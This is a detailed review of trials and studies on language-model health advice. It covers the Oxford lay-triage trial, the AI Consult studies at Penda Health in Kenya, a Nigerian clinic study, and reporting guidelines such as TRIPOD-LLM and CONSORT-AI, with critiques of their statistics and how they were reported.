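Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider in each case. Any condition on their combined list counted as correct.

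Each participant read up to two scenarios that cast them as the patient. In one, the patient is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model from Cohere that searches the web before it answers) or a control group, which could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

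| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naming a relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Choosing the right level of care** | | | |
| Model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

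The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45–2.13). VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reported this as "76% more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If the chatbot users were right 34% of the time, the control group's rate $p$ would be given by

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.76 \times \frac{0.34}{0.66} \approx 0.91, \qquad p \approx 0.48$$

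That makes the control group about 40% more likely to name a relevant condition, which is still a large difference.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error for the difference between any two groups is about 5.6 percentage points, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Llama 3 could hardly have produced a large benefit anyway, because it chose the right level only 48.8% of the time on its own. Participants who copied all its answers would have gained about six points.

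Adam Mahdi, a senior author, told Science News that the AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it". His explanation fits the results for naming conditions better than those for choosing care, because the models alone chose the wrong care in 44% of cases. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found similarly modest scores for this kind of decision, at 57.8–76.0% for language models and 47.3–62.4% for laypeople.

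On their laboratory's website, Bean and colleagues wrote that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial's results support this for naming a condition, but not for deciding where to go for care, because neither group did better at that.

### How good advice got lost

On average across the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 95% of the answers the models gave on their own, 69% of the conversations and under 35% of the participants' final answers. In some conversations the model never mentioned a relevant condition, but more often it did and the participant left it out of the final answer.

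To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen transcripts. In 16 of them, the first message left out important details, and only seven of those 16 users added any symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Thirty transcripts are too few for a precise rate (the interval for incomplete first messages is roughly 36–70%), but users also leave out context when they aren't playing a role. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) found this in a collection of 11,000 real health conversations, along with leading questions that can push a model towards agreeing with the user.

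The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the model was right at first, then added wrong suggestions when the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a side issue, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In one conversation, the model gave a participant in the UK part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In one example, two GPT-4o users both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. GPT-4o told the first user to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency because the messages were so similar, but it was reasonable for the model to respond to the second with more urgency. Its mistake was to reassure the first user without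 asking how the headache began. A severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention even if it didn't start suddenly, since it could be meningitis.

Participants were poor at picking out the right condition when a model mentioned it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

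However, the scoring probably exaggerates the drop from 95% to 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and there was no penalty for wrong guesses. A model that named five conditions would have had almost four times as many chances to match as the average participant. The *Science* study's checklist had the same weakness. The comparison between chatbot users and the control group is more reliable because people wrote both sets of answers.

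### Exam scores and simulated patients

The team also checked whether exam scores would have predicted these results by giving the three models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Exam scores were also largely unrelated to which scenarios people found easy. Some of this mismatch could be noise, since there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, but the results don't support using exam scores as a substitute for testing the models with people.

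Simulated patients are a more promising substitute because they hold a conversation. The team had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, who consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants did. They also behaved too much alike, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

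The simulated patients also did not reliably show which scenarios would cause trouble for real users. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real users of the same model scored only two to three points higher on the level of care, and no higher on naming conditions. Each estimate rests on ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide enough to hide a moderate relationship. The gap in average scores is better evidence that the simulation was unrealistic.

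The tests with simulated patients also show that human users caused only part of the drop. Success at naming a condition fell from 95% to 61% when a second model played the patient, so more than half of the total drop occurred with no human in the conversation. One reason may be that the team had told the simulated patients to write short messages in lay language.

GPT-4o was only one simulator, and a better one might predict more. But *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research in which simulated users were too cooperative and answered more accurately than people. *SIM-UT* bases its simulated patients on real conversations from the services being tested, which should make them more realistic. Its developers still recommend monitoring live conversations after launch, because real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones.

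### Strengths and objections

This is one of the better-designed studies in the field. The researchers registered their design and analysis plan in advance, assigned people at random and didn't tell chatbot users which model they had. Similar numbers dropped out of each group. The conversations are public, and *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) has already used 12 of them to study how the models communicate. An important limit is that the registration covers only the comparison between groups of people. The team added the tests of the models alone afterwards, so the contrast between 95% and 34.5% was not part of the original plan.

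One objection to the test is that the participants weren't ill. Someone with gallstones can feel where it hurts, while a participant had to remember to copy that detail from the scenario. A real patient might be frightened, though, and explain the symptoms worse. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to limit the risk to participants, and all four groups faced the same artificial task. But using invented cases may have been a bigger handicap for the chatbot users, because they had to pass the details on to the chatbot.

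Participants also received £2.25 whatever they answered, so they had little reason to try hard. The control group received the same payment, so low effort is a weak explanation for the difference between groups. In an earlier German trial, reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) paid a small bonus for correct answers and still found no benefit from ChatGPT. Each participant judged a case before and after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Accuracy went from 54.8% to 54.2% among the 299 people who saw ChatGPT's advice, and from 53.2% to 64.5% among the 301 who saw Ada's.

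The German trial also partly answers the objection that ten scenarios are too few, because it used 27 descriptions written by real patients who were deciding whether to seek care. (Bean and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to rare conditions.) But the trial complicates the Oxford explanation. The German researchers entered each description in full and showed participants the reply, so users couldn't leave anything out, yet ChatGPT still didn't help. Either its advice was no better than participants' own judgement or they didn't follow it. The gain with Ada suggests people change their minds when they get the right kind of advice.

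### A result about 2024 models

The age of the models is the hardest objection to answer. Testing ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024. The team posted a preprint in spring 2025. *Nature Medicine* received the manuscript on 4 May, accepted it on 22 October, published it on 9 February 2026 and later issued a publisher correction. Almost 16 months passed between the last conversation and publication, and peer review took less than six of those months.

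By then, the models were no longer current, as heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* noted. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, Meta had released Llama 4, and Cohere had released Command A. Llama 3 was already out of date when testing began, because Meta had released Llama 3.1 a month earlier.

A GP who co-wrote the study replied to this objection in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. The GP wrote that studies of triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but didn't name any. If the GP meant tests like Mount Sinai's, they don't answer the objection, because they had no human users. They show that newer chatbots can still give bad advice, but not whether people still struggle to use good advice.

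Results from older models can be badly misleading about newer ones. An earlier study found that GPT-3 judged urgency correctly in 34 of 48 vignettes (71%), about as well as laypeople with internet access (74.1%). In *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues (2024) gave the same vignettes to three newer models, which averaged 92.4%, close to the 91.3% of primary care physicians.

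The same letter shows why scores from different tests can't be combined to show a trend. GPT-4o scored 92% in its test but 64.7% in the Oxford study. Sorich and colleagues checked only whether a model correctly called a case urgent or non-urgent, while Bean and colleagues required the exact urgency level out of five.

Tests without people are easy to update. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, for example, compares 16 ChatGPT models on the same 45 vignettes, with ten attempts at each. A search found no repeat of the Oxford trial with people and newer models. The closest match is a Chinese trial that compared DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models with search engines and finished in July 2025. It aimed for 6,360 participants, according to a copy of its registry record on Syfrah (2025). No results seem to have appeared. The investigators registered the trial more than four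 months after it ended. They excluded chatbot users who took less than six minutes, but search-engine users only if they took less than three. This could remove more careless people from the chatbot group and make the chatbots look better.

### What a newer model could change

The percentages in the Oxford trial are specific to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, as are errors such as the Australian phone number. People will probably keep leaving out details with newer models, since that habit doesn't depend on the model. These omissions may do less harm if the model asks for the missing information, such as when a headache started, and the newer models in the Macquarie tests often asked the patient questions. But better questions wouldn't necessarily help people choose among the model's suggestions, which is where the Oxford participants lost the most.

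Two newer studies involve real patients, but neither repeats the Oxford comparison. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which patients used a chatbot before seeing a doctor. Their doctors prescribed less and ordered more tests, in line with the chatbot's advice, although the researchers don't claim that this improved patients' health. Different developers' models varied widely in how strongly they advised against medication, so the size of this effect could change with the next version. The practice of bringing a chatbot's advice to appointments is less likely to change.

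In the other study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 clinic patients while physicians watched. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging for a chatbot that interviews patients, but with only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have without the chatbot.

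Repeating the Oxford trial would be fairly cheap, since paying the original participants cost about £3,000. A repeat would need a new control group as well as new models. Bean and colleagues note that AI summaries in search results were still uncommon in 2024, but someone who searches for symptoms today may get an answer from a language model without opening a chatbot. The scenarios and their answers have also been online since the study, so newer models may have been trained on them. A good repeat would therefore add some unpublished scenarios to the original ten.

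## From fewer clinical errors to patient outcomes in Kenya

Unlike the Oxford trial, two large studies at Penda Health, a private network of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, involved real patients. In July 2025, Penda and OpenAI reported that clinicians who used a tool called AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In June 2026, a randomised trial of the same tool found no significant difference in how often patients' treatment failed. The error rates are process measures, which describe what clinicians did or wrote down, whereas treatment failure is meant to be a patient outcome, or what happened to the patient afterwards.

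### How physicians counted the errors

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Each time the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, AI Consult automatically sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns. Officers can ignore a yellow signal, but a red one opens a warning that they must acknowledge before continuing.

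Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned the clinicians at each clinic to work with or without the tool, for an overall total of 57 with it and 49 without. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579.

The error rates come from a much smaller random sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI recruited 108 physicians to rate the records and did not tell them about the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The headline figures use only visits from March onwards. The paper also reports how many visits it took to avoid one error, which lets readers estimate the error rates.

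| Visits with an error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) |

By this standard, clinicians who had the tool still made a treatment error in about half of their visits. The standard is fairly subjective, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether the treatment was an error (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement). Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so it isn't a reason to doubt the direction of the result.

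A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the written record. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who told a patient when to come back but didn't write it down could lose marks. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care.

The figures, including the 13% reduction in treatment errors, also reflect a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. In February, clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, and treatment errors were only 4.3% lower (interval −3.0 to 11.1). Penda then began weekly coaching and showed each clinician with the tool how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues.

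Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients gave no answer, and Korom and colleagues rightly called this comparison exploratory. Patients' behaviour, which the calls also covered, is an awkward measure of quality. Patients who had received inappropriate medicine, in a physician's judgement, were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those whose medicine was all appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

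The abstract leaves out the patients' answers, and OpenAI cited the 16% and 13% figures when it announced the study. Muriuki (2025) wrongly reported in a Kenyan news story, *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*, that *Nature Medicine* had published the study, which was a preprint. Okumu (2026) warned of "premature celebration" in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, three months before the trial results came out.

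### A trial that counted treatment failures

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few randomised trials in this field. The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Randomising individual patients would have been less useful, because officers could have applied what they learned from the tool to patients they treated without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, and the main analysis covered 9,347 of them.

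The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Korom and Kiptinness co-wrote the papers on both the trial and the first study, and they hold stock options in Penda, so the trial was not fully independent of the first study.

Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. The definition includes a few process measures, such as an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with only about 1% of them. Two Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians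 in Clinical Decision Making*, the sponsor, the health non-profit PATH, had described a similar aim of having fewer patients return with unresolved problems or need emergency care.

| | Treatment failed | Treatment did not fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 102 | 4,591 | 2.2% |
| Without the tool | 94 | 4,560 | 2.0% |

The crude odds ratio compares these counts directly:

$$\frac{102/4{,}591}{94/4{,}560} \approx 1.08$$

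Patients in the tool group therefore had slightly higher odds of treatment failure. But the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55–1.08), which means 23% lower odds with the tool.

### How adjustment reversed the direction

The two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, officers without the tool saw 585 of the trial's patients and officers with it saw 90. At Zimmerman, the figures were 401 and 1,088. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the tool group will have more failures even if the tool helps.

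The example below uses patient numbers close to those at Pipeline and Zimmerman, but the failures are invented.

| | Clinic with few failures | Clinic with many failures | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 12 of 600 (2.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |
| With the tool | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 44 of 1,100 (4.0%) | 45 of 1,200 (3.8%) |

The tool group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic with many failures. An adjusted analysis avoids this problem by mainly comparing patients at the same clinic. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for differences between clinics and between individual officers in their model. The 2025 study had less need for this adjustment because Penda had split the clinicians within each clinic, while the trial's paper describes no such split.

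Adjusting for the clinic is right here, so the adjusted figure deserves more weight than the crude one. But the adjustment is large. Dividing the crude 1.08 by the adjusted 0.77 gives 1.4, so the patients in the tool group must have had roughly 40% higher odds of failure for reasons unrelated to the tool. That is possible with such an uneven spread, but readers can't check it because the paper's tables don't give the failures for each clinic. The researchers have promised to release data and code within a year of publication. They report that the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

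Reports of the trial tended to give only one of the two results. An NPR story, Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), described a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the tool group had eight more failures. The press release, NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), gave only the 2.2% and 2.0% figures and left out the main analysis, which leaned towards a benefit.

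### Too few failures to detect a modest benefit

The adjusted interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher odds of treatment failure. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. This result is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or a slight harm. Their statement in the abstract that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" is therefore too definite, although they add in the same sentence that any benefit is probably modest.

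The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They partly attribute the imprecise result to fewer failures than expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed. The main problem was planning for a tool that would halve failures.

A standard formula shows how quickly the required number of patients grows when the expected effect is smaller:

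$$N = \frac{2D\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{0.9\,(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates without and with the tool. $D$ is the design effect, which accounts for patients sharing the same officer, and the researchers set it at 1.5. The 0.9 allows for losing contact with 10% of patients, and the other constants give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Reduction in treatment failures | Failure rates | Patients needed |
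|---|---|---|
| 50%, as the trial assumed | 2.0% to 1.0% | 7,700 |
| 23%, close to the trial's estimate | 2.0% to 1.54% | 43,000 |
| 13%, like the fall in treatment errors | 2.0% to 1.74% | 142,000 |

The trial's own target was 9,000, slightly more than this formula gives. The last row is the most relevant to the 2025 headline. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and all errors were equally risky, then 13% fewer errors would mean 13% fewer failures. The trial was far too small to detect that. So even if the 2025 result was correct and the whole improvement reached patients, a non-significant result was likely. (The benefit could be larger if the tool mostly prevents the most dangerous errors.)

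Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The paper gives a figure of more than 100,000, but for rarer events such as hospitalisation and death. The researchers decided not to extend the trial because of the cost and effort.

Earlier use of the tool may also have narrowed the difference between the trial's groups. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used a previous version in 47% of Penda's consultations in mid-2024, so many officers in the control group had probably worked with AI Consult before. In the 2025 study, clinicians seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but hardly changed in the group without it. If officers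 in the trial's control group still applied what they had learned from AI Consult, the trial would have underestimated the tool's benefit for clinicians who had never used it.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The trial does partly replicate the 2025 finding about the quality of the records, with new raters and a different funder. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to those with the tool. The odds ratios were 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for complete notes, all clearly significant. The effect is in the same direction as in 2025, but the sizes can't be compared, because the trial reports odds ratios on a rating scale and the earlier study reported percentage reductions in errors.

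The researchers also counted specific decisions, and these didn't improve.

| Measure | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic decision for a patient with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Malaria drug prescribed without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |
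| Malnutrition diagnosed in a child under five | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |
| Identified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) |

Only the difference for diabetes risk was statistically significant, and it favoured the group without the tool. The researchers suggest that the tool helped officers recognise patients who already had diabetes, which moved those patients out of the "at risk" category. Several other comparisons are too small to rule out a real improvement.

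Physicians who read the notes thought the treatment plans were better, but the researchers found no clear change when they counted particular treatments and diagnoses. The tool may have improved decisions that nobody counted separately, or it may have improved the written plans more than the treatment. The physicians' judgments and the counts are both process measures, but a well-written note is less likely to influence a count of correct prescriptions.

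Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost 4 cents per patient. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, though, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and running the rest of the system.

### Unsafe advice and ignored advice

The panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert. It considered 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 clearly unsafe or inappropriate. The last two groups make up 4.2% (95% interval about 3.1–5.6%). This rate applies only to outputs with red alerts, and it doesn't cover dangers for which the tool raised no alert.

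Officers fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision was justified in only 284 cases. Since most of the advice was good, officers probably missed many chances to improve care. This may be another reason patient outcomes changed so little.

However, care would not necessarily be safer if officers followed the tool's advice more often. In the study of the 2024 version, physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 records (7.8%). In 67 of those cases, some or all of the harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all records, but they did not reliably separate good advice from bad. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients. The 7.8% can't be compared with the trial's 4.2% because the tool had changed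 and the earlier reviewers looked at all of the advice, not just red alerts.

In the trial's analysis, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it were hospitalised or died. The reviewers didn't attribute any of these events to the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval was 0.30 to 1.94, so the result is compatible with nearly twice the odds of a serious event. The abstract nevertheless says that the tool "was safe". Agweyu and colleagues are more careful in the discussion, where they warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety.

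### Asking the physician who saw the patient

In both Kenyan studies, the physicians who rated the quality of care relied on records that the tool had influenced. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and drafted a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined the same patient, provided the actual treatment, and later graded both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

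The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this share by only 0.9 percentage points (95% interval roughly from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 2). This measure doesn't count improvements to plans that still had an error, but the more detailed ratings didn't show much improvement either. Missing medications became 2.5 points less common, and tests that the physicians considered unhelpful became slightly more common.

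The results for laboratory testing were similar. The feedback led health workers to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. They also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, but only one of each was positive. The share of patients whose plan had the wrong treatment for these three conditions didn't change significantly.

Abaluck and colleagues then asked experienced academic physicians to grade the plans of 59 patients from the written notes. These reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients reported a fall of only 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The sample is small, the researchers had picked the patients partly because their plans had scored badly or changed a lot, and the intervals for the two estimates overlap.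 But this is the most direct evidence that reviewers who work from records may see more improvement than a physician who has met the patient. It is a good reason to be cautious about the size of the Kenyan error reductions, though not about whether errors fell.

The model's advice itself was mixed. It made nearly four suggestions for changes per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer. Their judgment was therefore only a weak filter. (Another language model, GPT-5, did this sorting, so the percentages are approximate.)

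The reviewers who worked from notes may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model had recommended more care. The academic physicians expected this to improve health more than the clinic physicians did, perhaps because they knew more about the long-term risks, or because they hadn't met the patients and couldn't judge whether they would keep up the treatment. Treating high blood pressure can prevent a stroke years later, which a 14-day trial can't detect. In the Kenyan trial, however, officers with the tool didn't diagnose or treat high blood pressure more often, so there is no sign yet of this delayed benefit.

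## What reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD-LLM and CONSORT-AI change

The paper on the Kenyan trial gives the model's settings, the number of patients at each clinic and the events that counted as treatment failures, so outsiders can question the analysis in detail. Many papers on medical language models leave out such basics. To fix this, researchers have written several reporting guidelines for medical AI.

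### Which guideline fits which study

| Guideline | What it covers |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (often written TRIPOD-AI) | Models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, such as a patient's risk of dying |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Development and testing of language models for medical tasks |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Tests of a language model's accuracy |
| CHART | Tests of chatbots that give health advice |
| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use of an AI tool in real clinics |
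| SPIRIT-AI | Plans for randomised trials of AI tools |
| CONSORT-AI | Reports of completed randomised trials |

Some of these guidelines overlap, so the Mount Sinai triage test could have followed TRIPOD-LLM, MI-CLEAR-LLM or CHART. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items divided into 50 subitems, 32 of which apply to every study. MI-CLEAR-LLM has only six items and is intended as a minimum.

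The last three guidelines cover studies of a tool in use. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) used DECIDE-AI for an early evaluation of a newborn-care tool at two public facilities in Kenya (*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*). *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines' Adherence in Nephrology* explains that a later, larger trial would use SPIRIT-AI for its protocol and CONSORT-AI for its results.

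### The items that affect reliability

To repeat a test, another team needs the model's exact version, the dates of the queries, the full prompt and settings such as temperature. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which researchers gave GPT-4o four emergency cases, 250 times each, at five temperatures. When the cases included examination findings, the model's leading diagnosis was always right at a temperature of 0 but 89.4% of the time at 1. The average number of different diagnoses it produced rose from 4.5 to about 26. If a paper names GPT-4o but not the temperature, readers can't tell which of these behaviours it measured.

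The number of runs matters for the same reason. Error analysis is especially important for safety, because two models with the same score can make very different mistakes.

To help readers judge contamination, MI-CLEAR-LLM requires authors to say whether any test data was used to train the model or develop the prompts. Under TRIPOD-LLM, authors give the dates of the oldest and newest text in both the training and the test data. Authors who test a commercial model often can't know this, and TRIPOD-LLM lets them state that the information is unavailable.

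CONSORT-AI was published in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It requires trial reports to state the AI tool's version and include an analysis of its errors, but it has no item for prompts or temperature.

### How often papers report these items

Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, checked 159 studies against MI-CLEAR-LLM. They searched PubMed for studies from November 2022 to June 2024 and kept only original research from journals in the top tenth of their specialty by impact factor. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, used items from MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM to examine 246 radiology studies published by the end of 2024. Ko, Hwang and colleagues applied CONSORT-AI's 14 AI-specific items to 74 reports of randomised trials published up to April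 2026.

| Item reported | 159 studies in leading journals | 246 radiology studies | 74 trial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 96.9% | 27.6% | 23.0% |
| Date of queries | 50.9% | 35.8% | – |
| Prompt | 49.1% | 41.1% | 27.0% |
| Handling of random variation, or number of runs | 15.1% | 22.8% | – |
| Settings such as temperature | – | 16.7% | – |
| Whether test data were independent | 13.2% | – | – |
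| Error analysis | – | – | 36.5% |
| Access to the tool or its code | – | – | 41.9% |

The gap in the first row probably comes mostly from different definitions. "GPT-4" is a version in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI released several models under that name, and Suh and colleagues counted only exact versions. To meet the trial audit's standard, authors also had to state, for example, whether the version changed during the trial.

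The prompt figures also differ in what they count. Ko, Heo and colleagues counted any study that gave at least some detail of the exact wording, while the radiology figure includes only studies that gave their full prompts. Another 33% of the radiology studies gave examples of their prompts, and 26% gave nothing. The trial figure refers to system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

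"Adherence" is a slightly unfair word for the first column, because all 159 studies came out before MI-CLEAR-LLM was published in September 2024. The figures show what the studies reported without its guidance. The median study met six of the checklist's 14 components, and none met more than 11. Chong Hyun Suh co-wrote the checklist, this review and the radiology review, so neither review is fully independent of the checklist. But whether a paper contains a prompt or a date is a fairly factual question, and the two reviewers in the first study agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.69).

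In the radiology review, the share of studies that reported full prompts fell from 51.6% before TRIPOD-LLM went online on 25 July 2024 to 30.3% afterward. The share that reported exact model versions barely changed (26.6% to 28.7%). These figures are weak evidence about whether TRIPOD-LLM works, because the later group covers only about five months and many of its authors must have submitted their papers before the guideline existed.

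Some of the trial audit's low figures reflect its all-or-nothing scoring. A report got credit for an item only if it answered every question the auditors had derived from that item. For the item on how researchers acquired and selected the input data, 12.2% of the reports passed, although the average report answered 46.2% of the questions.

Reporting was worst on the handling of poor-quality input, which none of the 72 eligible reports described fully. CONSORT-AI's developers had data such as medical images in mind, and a trial can set a minimum resolution for a scan. With a chatbot, poor-quality input means something like a patient forgetting to say when a headache started. Ko, Hwang and colleagues conclude that the missing information is partly the authors' fault and partly due to items that don't fit language models. Even so, a trial could report how often users left out important details,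 as the Oxford researchers did for a sample of their conversations.

Other audits found similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to the studies it reviewed and found that authors often left out how they had set up and prompted the model. For prediction models, average adherence to TRIPOD+AI was 28% in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* and 60% in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*. These figures come from different fields and assessors, so they don't show which field reports better.

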